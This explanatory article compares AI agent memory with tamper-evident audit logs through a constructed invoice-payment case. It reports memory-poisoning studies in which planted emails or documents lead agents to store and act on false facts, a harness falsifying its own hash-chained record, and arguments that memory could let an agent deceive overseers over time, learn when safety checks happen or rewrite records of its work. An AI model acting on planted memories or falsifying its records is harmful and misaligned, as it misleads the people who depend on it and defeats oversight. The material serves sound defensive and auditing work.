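# Audit receipts and agent memory: what each can prove about an AI agent's past decisions

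## What are audit receipts and agent memory?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, together with the software that runs it. It can send an email, query a database or pay a bill. Its work produces both memory and audit records. Agent memory is stored text or data that the agent reads in later work and can change or delete. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events, kept so that other people can check what the agent did. An audit receipt is a record, usually of a single action, whose signature lets a third party verify it without trusting whoever provides it.

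These records matter because agents now take actions with consequences outside a chat window, such as deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Auditable Agents*, describes an office agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The firm then wants to know what happened, whether the agent followed the firm's policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that most deployed systems don't let a firm answer any of these questions with confidence.

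Memory and audit trails both seem to offer a record of an agent's past decisions. They are easy to confuse because both are mostly text about the agent's past, and the same program often writes both.

### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model on its own takes in text (its context) and returns more text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent as a system that combines one or more calls to such a model with external interaction, and the harness as the execution system around the model. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state and when a run stops. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, summarises this as Agent = Model + Harness, a formula that the software company LangChain popularised in a series of engineering articles in early 2026.

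A model acts by making tool calls. To pay an invoice, for example, it outputs the name of a payment tool and arguments such as the invoice number, amount and account. The harness, not the model, then runs the payment program, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one harness built on this loop. On each pass, the harness assembles the context, calls the model, and either delivers a final answer or runs a tool and collects the result. It also checks whether the context is long enough to need condensing.

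Before the first pass, that harness writes a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions at the start of the context and includes memory from earlier sessions. When an agent with this design "remembers" something, the model is using a stored note that the harness pasted into the prompt.

The harness usually keeps both the agent's memory and the log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes both jobs in its definition of the harness, which maintains the agent's memory and instruments every step for logging, tracing and debugging. A bug or an intruder in the harness can therefore affect both records.

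### Memory stores

A memory store is where the harness keeps what the agent may need next time. It can be simple. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text files, append-only structured notes and small SQLite databases, arranged in short-term and long-term tiers.

Orogat (2026) explains in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* that memory lets an agent carry earlier decisions and constraints into new sessions, which avoids the need to supply the same background again. Most systems borrow four operations from ordinary databases: create, read, update and delete. Some overwrite a stored fact when a conflicting one arrives, while others only append new entries and later evict old ones because of age or lack of space. Orogat lists auditing past decisions as a use of memory, but also observes that overwriting destroys the chain of evidence. Memory is therefore useful to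 an auditor only until the relevant entries are overwritten or evicted.

### A constructed case: invoice 123

The following is a constructed case, with no real firm, supplier or agent behind it. A firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers.

- On 2 March the agent reads an email and stores the note "supplier's bank account has changed", together with the new account details.
- On 4 March it pays invoice 123 to the new account.
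- On 10 March a later note overwrites the first one.
- On 20 March the supplier says that it was never paid.

It is unclear what went wrong. A fraudster may have written the email, the email may have been genuine but the account number wrong, or the money may have arrived and the supplier's bookkeeper missed it. To find out, the firm would like to know what the note contained on 4 March, whether the harness had put it into the model's context before the payment, whether anyone approved the payment, and where the money went. By 20 March the memory store holds only the text from 10 March.

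### Ordinary logs and append-only logs

An ordinary log is a file that a program adds a line to whenever something happens. Developers keep logs mainly to find bugs. Anyone who can write to the file can usually also edit or delete lines without leaving a trace in the file.

An audit log is a log kept as evidence. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Its definitions of *audit trail* are stricter and require the record to be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the events that led to an operation. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for the payment-card industry, also wants the trail to be "independently verifiable".

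It is hard to get an independent record of what an agent did. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that commercial monitoring products collect their traces from the agent, its runtime or a proxy that the operator controls. If someone has hijacked the agent or its code is faulty, the misbehaving code also writes the trace.

An append-only log accepts new entries at the end and offers no way to change or remove old ones. In the invoice case, the 10 March note would appear below the 2 March note, and both would be readable on 20 March. But this rule applies only to changes made through the logging software, so an administrator who controls the underlying disk may still be able to replace the whole file. Being append-only also doesn't make a file an audit trail. The append-only notes in the list of memory stores above are there for the agent to search.

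### Hashes, signatures and receipts

Stronger guarantees come from two cryptographic tools. The first is the cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file or message into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is one byte or many gigabytes, and changing a single bit of the input gives a very different result, according to *Cryptographic Hash Function*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry compares the result to a fingerprint and says that an approved function should make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash.

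Suppose the firm had stored the hash of its note in a safe place on 2 March. On 20 March, anyone who produced what they claimed was the original note could hash it and compare the result with the stored hash. A match would show that the text was identical to the original. The text can't be recovered from the hash, so if the only copy of the note were lost, the firm would have nothing to compare the hash with.

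A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the linked public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides evidence of who signed, evidence that the data has not changed since, and a barrier against the signer later denying the signature. It does not keep the content secret. IEEE's *Digital signatures* stresses that the evidence of origin depends on how well the signer guards the private key. A thief with a copy of that key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

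A receipt for an agent's action combines the two tools. In Figuera's proposed design, a receipt holds an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the time, and whether the action succeeded, failed or was refused. The service that received the agent's request signs the receipt. For invoice 123, that service would be the bank. Because the receipt holds a hash of the payment instruction, not the instruction itself, an auditor would need the original to see which account it named.

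Other projects use "receipt" for records with a different signer. Figuera's survey includes Agent Receipts, in which the agent's own platform signs, and the Agent Passport System, in which the executing agent signs its record of the action. Readers therefore have to check whose key signed a receipt. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a proposed internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, uses the word more narrowly, for a signed proof that a given statement is in a log. This proof doesn't show whether the statement is true.

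### Append-only, tamper-evident, tamper-proof

"Append-only", "tamper-evident" and "tamper-proof" mean different things, though vendors and engineers use them almost interchangeably. In an append-only log, the software only permits adding new entries. In a tamper-evident log, a checker can later detect whether someone has altered an entry. A tamper-proof log would be one that nobody can alter at all.

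The vocabulary comes partly from hardware. *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011) discusses physical devices, where tampering should leave an irreversible change that a later inspection can observe, such as a seal broken to open the case. Smith reports that engineers regard "tamper-proof" as "merely an aspiration".

Software has the same limit. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the party keeping the log may be dishonest, and consider it impractical to stop that party from destroying or altering records it holds. They aim to detect tampering, which requires somebody to examine the log, however good the cryptography is. A tamper-evident log can reveal that an entry is missing, but restoring the entry requires a copy kept somewhere else.

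Nian and colleagues rank these protections on a four-level scale, from lowest to highest: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Each entry in a hash-chained record carries a hash of the entry before it. An append-only log does not count as tamper-evident on this scale, because nothing cryptographic ties its entries together.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

All of these techniques protect existing entries, but they don't establish whether the record is complete or correct. Much confusion about audit trails comes from treating integrity, completeness and correctness as one property.

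*Integrity* means that the recorded entries have not changed since they entered the log. *Completeness* means that the log contains every event it should contain. *Truth* means that events happened as the entries describe them. Suppose a log entry from 4 March records that the agent paid invoice 123 to the new account. The entry has integrity if it reads the same on 20 March as it did on 4 March. The log is complete if it also contains every other event it should, such as the overwriting of the note on 10 March, or a second payment if there was one. The entry is true if the money went to that account on that day.

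Any of the three can fail while the others hold. Financial auditors have long used part of this distinction. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adopts an international auditing standard's distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (no event is missing from the record), and treats integrity as separate from both. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The recorder guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it, but not that every event does.

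Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, sort the faults of a record into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. Omissions damage completeness, and fabrications damage truth. A rewrite damages integrity if someone changes an entry after the harness has logged it, and a hash chain can expose the change. If the harness logs a false entry in the first place, the hash chain can't expose it because there is no earlier version for it to differ from. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

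A log can correctly record a false message. In the invoice case, an entry of 2 March may state that the agent received an email announcing a new bank account. That entry can be intact and true even if a fraudster wrote the email, so no check on the log will reveal the fraud.

### Memory and audit trail compared

Memory and audit trails differ most in what may happen to an old entry and how long it must be kept. Crosby and Wallach write that the US has more than 10,000 regulations on how data is stored and managed, and that many countries require businesses to retain financial, medical and other records. But an agent's working notes typically last only as long as they are useful or there is room for them. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual systems depart from it.

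| | Agent memory | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To help the agent with later work | To let other people check what the agent did |
| Writer | The agent, through its harness | Usually the harness; in some designs also a service or gateway outside it |
| Permitted changes | Adding, rewriting, merging and deleting | Adding at the end; a correction is a new entry |
| Reader | The agent, in a later step or session | An auditor, the agent's owner, a business partner or a court |
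| Retention | Until something newer replaces the entry, or age or lack of space pushes it out | For a period that law, contract or company policy sets |

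## What can an agent's memory show about a past decision?

An agent's memory can help explain a past decision if the relevant note still exists in the form it had when the agent acted. That depends on how the memory product treats outdated notes. Mem0, one of the better-known products, reversed its approach in April 2026.

### From an email to a stored note

In many systems, a language model creates notes by extracting short statements from an email or conversation, and this first step already loses information. Suppose the email in the invoice case said that the new account applied from 1 March and that the supplier's finance director would confirm the change by phone. The note might hold only the account details. Someone who reads it later can't tell that the email promised a call, or that the agent paid without waiting for one.

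The system usually stores each note with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. For each new task, the system computes an embedding q and compares it with the embedding m of each stored note. A common measure is the cosine similarity, (q · m) / (|q| |m|), which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The system then adds the highest-scoring notes to the model's context. For example, the task "Pay invoice 123" should score high against a note about the supplier's bank account and low against a note about lunch.

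Meanwhile the store keeps changing. New statements repeat or contradict old ones, and the system has to merge them, overwrite the old ones or keep both. Some systems also condense groups of notes into summaries. Users and developers delete notes or set them to expire.

### How three current designs treat an old note

Mem0 is a memory service that developers attach to their agents. *Mem0* (2025) introduced the original design, in which a language model compared each new fact with similar stored facts and chose one of four operations. *GASim* (2026), a paper on social simulation, lists them as ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP (no change). A notice of a new bank account would normally have led to an UPDATE, which replaced the old details.

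The current version of Mem0 only adds memories. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the step that reconciled new facts with old ones was slow and sometimes erased information that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store now keeps both locations. It also keeps the agent's statements, such as "I've booked your flight", which the old version often ignored. After the invoice payment, the store might therefore contain a note that the agent had paid. An investigator should treat that note as the agent's claim and compare it with the bank's records.

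zby, who examined Mem0's open-source code from outside the company, found no step in the ordinary writing path where the model can choose to update or delete. Deletion remains possible by other routes. Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide for developers, points them to a delete function and to expiry dates if the store grows too large. The guide adds that Mem0 doesn't re-process older memories, so a fact that the previous version overwrote stays lost.

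File-based memory is simpler, as the agent keeps its notes in text files and edits them. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the language model Claude requests operations such as viewing a file, replacing a phrase or deleting a file, and the developer's application carries them out. The application keeps a history of old text only if the developer builds one. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service, hosted by Anthropic, in which every change creates a new version. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records the time, the type of change, the content and its hash, and whether an agent session, a person, a service account or an API key made the change.

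Zep stores memory as a graph, a network in which facts link people, companies and other things. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes three layers: the raw messages, the facts extracted from them, and summaries of related groups. When a new message contradicts a fact, Zep tries to mark the old fact as invalid and keeps it in the graph. In an example from Zep, a customer called Kendra loves her Adidas shoes until they break, then prefers Puma. Zep marks the old preference as invalid and adds the facts that her shoes broke and that she now prefers Puma.

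Zep can store four times for each fact. Two record when Zep created the fact in its database and when it marked the fact as superseded. The other two, which Zep infers from the messages, record when the fact became true in the world and when it stopped being true. According to the *nodes and edges* documentation for Graphiti, the graph engine behind Zep, each fact also lists the messages that mentioned it. Graphiti stores an email's date separately from the date it processed the email, which matters if someone loads a mailbox months later.

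### The invoice case on 20 March

If the store overwrites entries, the firm finds only the text of 10 March, perhaps with a creation date and the date of the last update. A backup may happen to hold the earlier text. Hendrickson's *No AI memory benchmark tests what actually breaks* describes recovering a wiped database from backups and finding that some entries differed between the copies of 3 March and 9 March. The later copy alone would not have shown that those entries had ever held different values.

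A store with versions gives the firm the full text from 2 March, including the account details, along with the session that wrote it and the session that replaced it. The firm can then establish what the store held on 4 March, provided somebody checks before the versions are deleted. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and recent versions of an existing file for longer. If the supplier had complained in mid-April, the 2 March version might have been gone. Someone with the right access can also redact an old version. This keeps the entry and its author but blanks the content and the hash, so the firm could no longer check a copy of the note from elsewhere against the hash. Deleting the whole store deletes all its versions.

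Recording two kinds of time helps with a different problem. Suppose the note of 10 March gave a third account and said that it had applied since 3 March. If Zep interpreted both messages correctly, the fact about the account that the agent paid would now have these times:

- Created on 2 March, superseded on 10 March
- True from 1 March, no longer true from 3 March

The store treated the fact as current on day *d* if created ≤ *d* < superseded. The fact was true on day *d*, according to the firm's present information, if true-from ≤ *d* < no-longer-true. When the agent paid on 4 March, the first condition held and the second did not. Its memory still listed the account as current, one day after the supplier had stopped using it. The firm has reason to ask why the correction arrived so late before blaming the agent for ignoring one.

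A person could also work this out from old versions if their text contained the dates. Zep does it automatically but can make mistakes. Orogat points out that Zep relies on a language model to notice contradictions, and that the model silently misses some of them. When it misses one, both conflicting accounts would remain in the graph as current.

| Question on 20 March | Store that overwrites | Store that keeps versions | Store with two kinds of time |
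|---|---|---|---|
| What did the note say on 4 March? | Only the 10 March text remains | The full text of 2 March | The extracted fact, marked as superseded |
| When did it change? | At most, the time of the last update | The time and author of each change | The times when the system recorded and superseded it |
| When did the account apply? | Only if the remaining text gives a date | Only if an old version gives a date | Start and end dates, which the system inferred |
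| Where did the note come from? | Only if the remaining text names the source | The session that wrote it | The source message |
| Did the model read it before paying? | Unknown | Unknown from the versions | Unknown from the fact |

### What the store held and what the model read

The last row of the table is the same for all three stores because their histories record only what was stored. The model acted on its context, which usually contains a small selection from the store. Mem0 returns ten memories per search by default and drops any that score below a threshold. If the firm had forty notes about this supplier, the one about the bank account could have ranked eleventh and been left out of the results.

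Running the same search on 20 March doesn't establish what the original search returned, because the store contains newer notes by then and the ranking may have changed for other reasons. Mem0 ranks recently used memories higher and idle ones lower. Orogat proposes a general rule under which every retrieval raises the weight of the notes it returns. That may well help the agent, but an investigator's searches could then change the ranking that the investigator is trying to reconstruct.

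An agent may not retrieve a stored memory when making a decision, and a memory it does retrieve may not affect what it does. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed false memories among ordinary ones, then gave assistants built on six language models a task in a new session. For tasks that required the assistant to act, a separate model selected which memories to retrieve. It picked the false memory in 94–98% of cases when the task was related to it, and in 13–18% when the task was not. With the false memory in context, the assistants acted on it in 60–89% of the related tasks.

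So when the task was closely related to the note, as paying the supplier was, the note's presence in the store is decent evidence that the model saw it. This is still an inference from a typical rate, though it is safer in systems that put every stored memory in the context, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does. With Anthropic's hosted service, the firm could look for the agent's file reads in the session's event stream, which is separate from the version history.

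### Planted memories

Even if the firm has the text of 2 March and can show that the model read it, the firm still doesn't know whether the supplier wrote the email. Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store false or harmful text through material it reads in its normal work, so the attacker needs no access to the memory store.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack nearly identical to the invoice case. An attacker's email gives a false new address for a colleague, the agent saves it, and a later message meant for the colleague goes to the attacker. Torres and colleagues tested this kind of attack on five agent designs with four language models. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% later took effect. The agents had few rules about what to save. Stricter rules, combined with a check on each retrieved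 memory, greatly reduced the attack's success rate.

The study by Pulipaka and colleagues shows much more variation. They hid false memories in 700 realistic document samples, including news articles, legal filings, code and financial transcripts. In 200 of the samples, the false memory was meant to change what the assistant did, such as how it used its tools. When the assistants managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of these and GPT-5.4 stored 97%. The full attack, in which a false memory is stored, retrieved and used, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. Storage also depended on the harness, and GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories under setups modelled on other companies' products. Improved instructions to the model blocked many attacks, but attacks adapted to those instructions sometimes got through. With adapted attacks, the rate on Kimi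 K2.6 for memories about conversational behaviour rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. These were leading models in spring 2026, and the rates may not carry over to their successors.

A planted memory looks normal to an investigator because the system has turned the attacker's sentence into the same kind of short statement as every other note. The version history correctly lists the agent's session as the author, because the agent did write the note. Many of the memories in this study were false statements about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address, so they read as if the user had asked for them.

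A link to the source can separate a planted note from a genuine one. If the note of 2 March links to the stored email, the firm can examine the sender's address and ask the supplier whether it sent the message. Without the link, the note "supplier's bank account has changed" reads the same whether it came from the supplier or a thief.

Telling an agent where stored text came from may also prevent some damage. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) reports that in tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, a warning that stored text came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. Contamination still occurred in a third of cases, so a label is a weak defence on its own. Saving everything is not safe either. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents which store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to poison.

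### Why memory has to change

Agents sometimes need to overwrite old facts, because memory exists to help an agent act today and old facts interfere with that. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back* gives the hypothetical example of a user who has a baby in March and asks for no more restaurants with outdoor seating. In September the agent suggests a rooftop bar because, although it had stored the correction, its search ranked the older preference higher. If the agent had stored both an old and a new bank account, the same error could make it pay the wrong one.

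Models are not good at resolving conflicting memories on their own. The same article cites a benchmark of 400 scenarios with such conflicts, in which the best model recognised and applied the change only 55.2% of the time. Mem0 reports that its add-only design scored 35.7 and 32.5 out of 100 for resolving contradictions in its two largest tests. Old notes also take up space in the context. Orogat describes a store that contains the same project deadline twice beside its replacement, and later discards the deadline because of its age but keeps a remark about lunch.

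Overwriting only partly solves the problem. A user who says "I never said I was vegetarian" withdraws a fact without supplying a replacement. The store may also hold that fact in several wordings, and updating one leaves the others unchanged. The remedy in the tianpan.co article is to find every version and mark it invalid, with a date, so that people can still see what the agent's memory held at an earlier time.

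Sometimes people want the text deleted, and the law may require it. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that users should be able to delete an agent's memories of particular events and add new ones. DeChant also proposes that people should be able to interpret the memories and detach them from the rest of the system. The paper further proposes that the agent should not be able to edit its memories, because an agent whose reward depends on its own reports could rewrite its memory of the work instead of improving the work.

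DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories and keeping them accurate. The file-based tools above go against the ban on editing by agents, because those agents edit their notes to keep them useful. Editing by users is also a problem, because if a firm can add a memory of something that never happened to the agent, the store is poor evidence unless it records who added what.

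The same paper explains why an agent's memory deserves attention even when no outsider has altered it. Good records would help people monitor an agent and explain what it did. They would also help the agent deceive people over a long period, because it would have to keep track of what it had done and what it had told them, and it might learn when safety checks usually take place. DeChant's experimental support is modest. In a simulation, GPT-4 under pressure used strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude substitute for long-term memory, and GPT-4 is an old model.

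### Deriving memory from a history

A system can keep its memory current and its past readable by storing an append-only history of what it observed and computing the current memory from that history. Hendrickson argues for this design after ChatGPT compared his workouts with earlier sessions that didn't match what he had logged. He couldn't tell whether the model had invented the numbers or the stored data had changed. He judges a memory system by whether it can show what changed and when, reconstruct what the agent believed on a given date, and identify the agent, session and input behind each fact.

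Hendrickson is partly promoting his own work, since he built a memory product, Neotoma, on these principles. His claim that Mem0 and Zep merge or replace memories when they consolidate them doesn't fit well with either company's current documentation. Still, his three questions are good ones to ask about the invoice case, and a store that overwrites its memories can't answer any of them.

Orogat formalizes this idea by giving each fact a history V = ⟨(v₁, t₁, π₁), …, (vₖ, tₖ, πₖ)⟩, where v is a value, t the time and π the source. For the supplier's account, the history would list the original account, the one from the 2 March email and the one from the 10 March note. An ordinary query returns only the latest value, vₖ, so the agent doesn't have to choose among the three accounts, but an investigator can query the earlier ones and their sources. A prototype called MemState runs such a store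 on an existing graph database, though Orogat has not yet benchmarked it against Mem0 or Zep.

Other research systems are taking a similar approach. *MoM* (2026) maintains the current state on top of a ledger of where each item came from. *EvoMemState* (2026) keeps explicit links between a memory and the one that replaced it, and also marks unresolved conflicts. Marking conflicts would suit the invoice case, where for some days the firm had two accounts and no good reason to trust either.

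A full history may help the agent as well as the auditor. Mem0 reports that its score for reasoning about time on one benchmark rose from 51.1 to 97.0 with its new version. The company ran the test itself. It also changed its search method in the same release, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to keeping old facts.

Histories need more storage as they grow, and computing the present state from them takes longer than reading one row. MemState limits the growth by compressing histories that the agent rarely uses, but this could remove detail that an investigator wants. Deletion also becomes harder. Orogat explains that one person's data can leave traces in the source records of other facts and in the weights that decide what the system retrieves, and deleting the original entry doesn't remove those traces.

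## How does a record become tamper-evident?

A log becomes tamper-evident when each entry carries a hash that depends on all the earlier entries, and somebody outside the log keeper's control holds a copy of a recent hash. The hashes alone offer little protection, because the log keeper can change the log and recalculate them.

### A hash chain for the invoice log

Suppose the firm in the invoice case keeps an audit log with four entries:

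- r₁, 2 March: the agent stores a note with the supplier's new account details.
- r₂, 4 March: the agent pays invoice 123 to the new account.
- r₃, 10 March: a later note overwrites the first one.
- r₄, 20 March: the supplier's complaint arrives.

A hash chain adds a hash to each entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The starting value h₀ is a constant, such as a row of zeros. For example, h₂ is the hash of h₁ followed by the text of r₂. Each hash depends on the previous hash and a new entry, so h₄ depends on every entry in the log.

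An entry's hash depends on its exact bytes. If one program writes the amount before the account number and another writes it after, the same payment gets two different hashes. The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this with an encoding that fixes the order of the fields and the form of the numbers.

Suppose an employee tries to hide the misdirected payment by changing the account number in r₂ to the supplier's old account. For each entry, a checker recalculates the hash from the entry and the stored hash before it, then compares the result with the entry's stored hash. The table shows what the checker finds if the employee changes only r₂, also replaces some of the hashes, or instead deletes the last two entries.

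| Check | r₂ changed | r₂ and h₂ changed | r₂, h₂, h₃ and h₄ changed | Entries 3 and 4 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂) | **Fails** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃) | Passes | **Fails** | Passes | No entry |
| h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ r₄) | Passes | Passes | Passes | No entry |
| Last hash matches a copy of h₄ kept elsewhere | Passes | Passes | **Fails** | **Fails** |

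When the employee changes only r₂, the checks on entries 3 and 4 still pass because they start from the stored h₂ and h₃, which have not changed. A checker that carried its own recalculated hashes forward would find mismatches at entries 2, 3 and 4.

### What the log's keeper can still do

The employee can make the altered log pass all its internal checks by recalculating three hashes, which takes well under a millisecond. Removing the entries after the second requires no calculation, because the first two entries already form a valid chain. Only the copy of h₄ kept elsewhere exposes these changes.

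Someone can also delete records from the middle of a log and re-seal the chain, which leaves the file internally consistent. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source recorder for agents, gives the example of deleting the records of an embarrassing Tuesday.

A secret key makes this harder for an intruder who doesn't have it. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) presents an agent governance system whose chain uses HMAC, a hash calculation that requires a secret key. The system relies on a trusted operator who holds that key. In the invoice case the operator would be the firm, so the supplier would have to trust the firm as much as before. Signatures have the same weakness if the firm signs its own log. According to the documentation of *hark*, another open-source agent recorder, "An operator-signed hash chain proves nothing against the operator." Some schemes also change keys over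 time to protect older entries after a break-in, but this works only if the keeper was honest until then.

### Linked timestamps

The idea of chaining records so that even their keeper can't rewrite them comes from work on dating documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) start with the laboratory notebook. Its numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later, and a notary or manager may stamp it regularly. Digital files have no such pages, so they looked for a way to date the data itself.

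In their simplest workable version, the client sends the hash of a document to a trusted service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never sees the document and doesn't need to keep any records. The internet standard RFC 3161 defines a protocol for these services, known as timestamping authorities.

If the firm had obtained a timestamp for h₂ on the evening of 4 March, nobody could later change r₂ and still match the timestamped hash. A timestamp from 20 March would be much weaker evidence, because the employee could have changed the entry before then. Haber and Stornetta note that a timestamp shows a document is at least as old as the stamp. It can't show that someone wrote the document on the date printed in it.

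A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates. Each certificate contains the client's hash, the time, a sequence number, details of the previous request and a hash of the earlier links. The service also tells each client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for its certificate, which should contain the disputed hash, and then check the following client's in the same way. The service can't insert a backdated document because it has already issued the certificates that would have to contain that document's hash. It could cheat only by preparing a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

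This resembles the hash chain in the invoice log, except that other people hold the links. Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version without a central service, in which the document's hash determines which *k* other users must sign and date it. To get a false date, a forger needs a document whose hash selects only dishonest users. If half of all users are dishonest and *k* is 40, that takes about a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts on average.

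The paper also describes how a company could timestamp its business records by adding the hash of each document to a daily log and having only the log timestamped in the evening. This works because people rarely know in advance which records they will want to change. Nobody at the firm had a reason to falsify the entry for invoice 123 on 4 March, and by 20 March it would have been too late to change it without detection.

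A timestamp can also remain valid after its hash function fails, if the holder gets a new timestamp with a stronger function beforehand. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) corrected a mistake in the original renewal method. The holder must submit the document and the old certificate together, because a new timestamp on the certificate alone doesn't help if someone can find another document with the same old hash. A firm that has to keep its logs for many years would need to plan for renewals.

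### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. Bayer and colleagues reduced this work by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash remained. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. By the end of March, the firm's log has eight entries, and the tree looks like this:

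```
                      root
                 /            \
            T1234              T5678
           /     \            /     \
        T12       T34      T56       T78
       /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
      T1   T2   T3   T4  T5   T6   T7   T8
      |    |    |    |   |    |    |    |
      r1   r2   r3   r4  r5   r6   r7   r8
```

T1 is the hash of r₁, T12 is the hash of T1 and T2 joined, and T1234 is the hash of T12 and T34 joined. A change to any entry changes every hash on the path above it, including the root.

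Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check that r₂, the payment, is in the log. The firm supplies r₂ and three hashes: T1, T34 and T5678. The auditor then makes these calculations:

1. Hash r₂ to get T2.
2. Hash T1 and T2 together to get T12.
3. Hash T12 and T34 together to get T1234.
4. Hash T1234 and T5678 together, and compare the result with the root.

If the two roots match, r₂ is the second entry in the log with that root. The auditor can check this without reading the other seven entries, which may concern other suppliers. In practice, the calculation adds one byte to the start of an entry and a different byte to the start of a pair of hashes, so that no one can present two joined hashes as an entry.

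### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the log. The auditor also needs to know whether today's version still contains everything from the last one. Crosby and Wallach found that with existing hash-chain logs, auditors had to examine every event between two versions to check this. In their 2009 design, the log keeper gives the auditor a short proof instead.

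If the auditor stored T1234, the root after the fourth entry, the proof is a single hash, T5678. The auditor hashes the two together and compares the result with the new root.

The check takes more work if the auditor stored the root on 10 March, when the log had three entries. That old root is the hash of T12 and T3, which doesn't appear in the larger tree. The firm supplies T3, T4, T12 and T5678. The auditor first hashes T12 and T3 together and compares the result with the old root. The auditor then combines T3 with T4 to get T34, T12 with T34 to get T1234, and T1234 with T5678 to get the new root. The same T12 and T3 went into both calculations, so the first three entries are the same in both versions.

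If the employee had edited r₂ after 10 March, T12 would have changed. The firm would need the old value to produce the old root and the new value to produce the new root, but the proof can include only one value of T12. The firm couldn't produce a valid proof without finding two inputs with the same hash.

### How large are the proofs?

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. In a hash chain of the same length, an auditor checking a random entry would need about 500,000 later hashes on average, or 16 MB. Hark's developer reports a proof of 14 hashes and 448 bytes, which is also 32 bytes per hash.

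Crosby and Wallach's proofs averaged 3,100 bytes for random events in a log of 80 million. A tree of that size has 27 levels, and their SHA-1 hashes took 20 bytes each, which would suggest proofs of only 27 × 20 = 540 bytes.

Two design choices explain most of the difference. Each proof includes the paths to both the requested event and the newest one, so that it can be checked on its own, and this takes up to 54 hashes. Each 20-byte hash also comes with 20 bytes of searchable information about the events beneath it, which brings the total to as much as 54 × 40 = 2,160 bytes. The rest is presumably the event itself, which averaged 175 bytes, and the encoding. The figure of about 3 KB is therefore plausible, but it describes a proof that contains more than a bare list of hashes. A hash chain would need an average of 40 million hashes of 20 bytes each, or 800 MB.

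The searchable information lets an auditor check that a list of results is complete. For example, each point in the tree could store the largest payment beneath it. If the auditor asks for all payments above €10,000, the firm returns those entries and enough of the tree to show that every omitted branch has a maximum of €10,000 or less. The firm can't omit a large logged payment without detection, but this check can't reveal payments that the harness never recorded.

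### Checkpoints, witnesses and equivocation

A checkpoint contains the number of entries in a log and a hash that covers all of them, called the root. The sample checkpoint in *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification for public logs, contains the log's name, its size (20,852,163 entries), the root and the log's signature. A checkpoint is only a few lines of text, so an outsider can store thousands of them without seeing any of the entries.

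A checkpoint only protects entries that were already in the log when the firm sent the checkpoint out. If the firm sends one every midnight and the agent pays the invoice at noon, the employee has twelve hours to rewrite the entry undetected. Sending checkpoints more often shortens that time.

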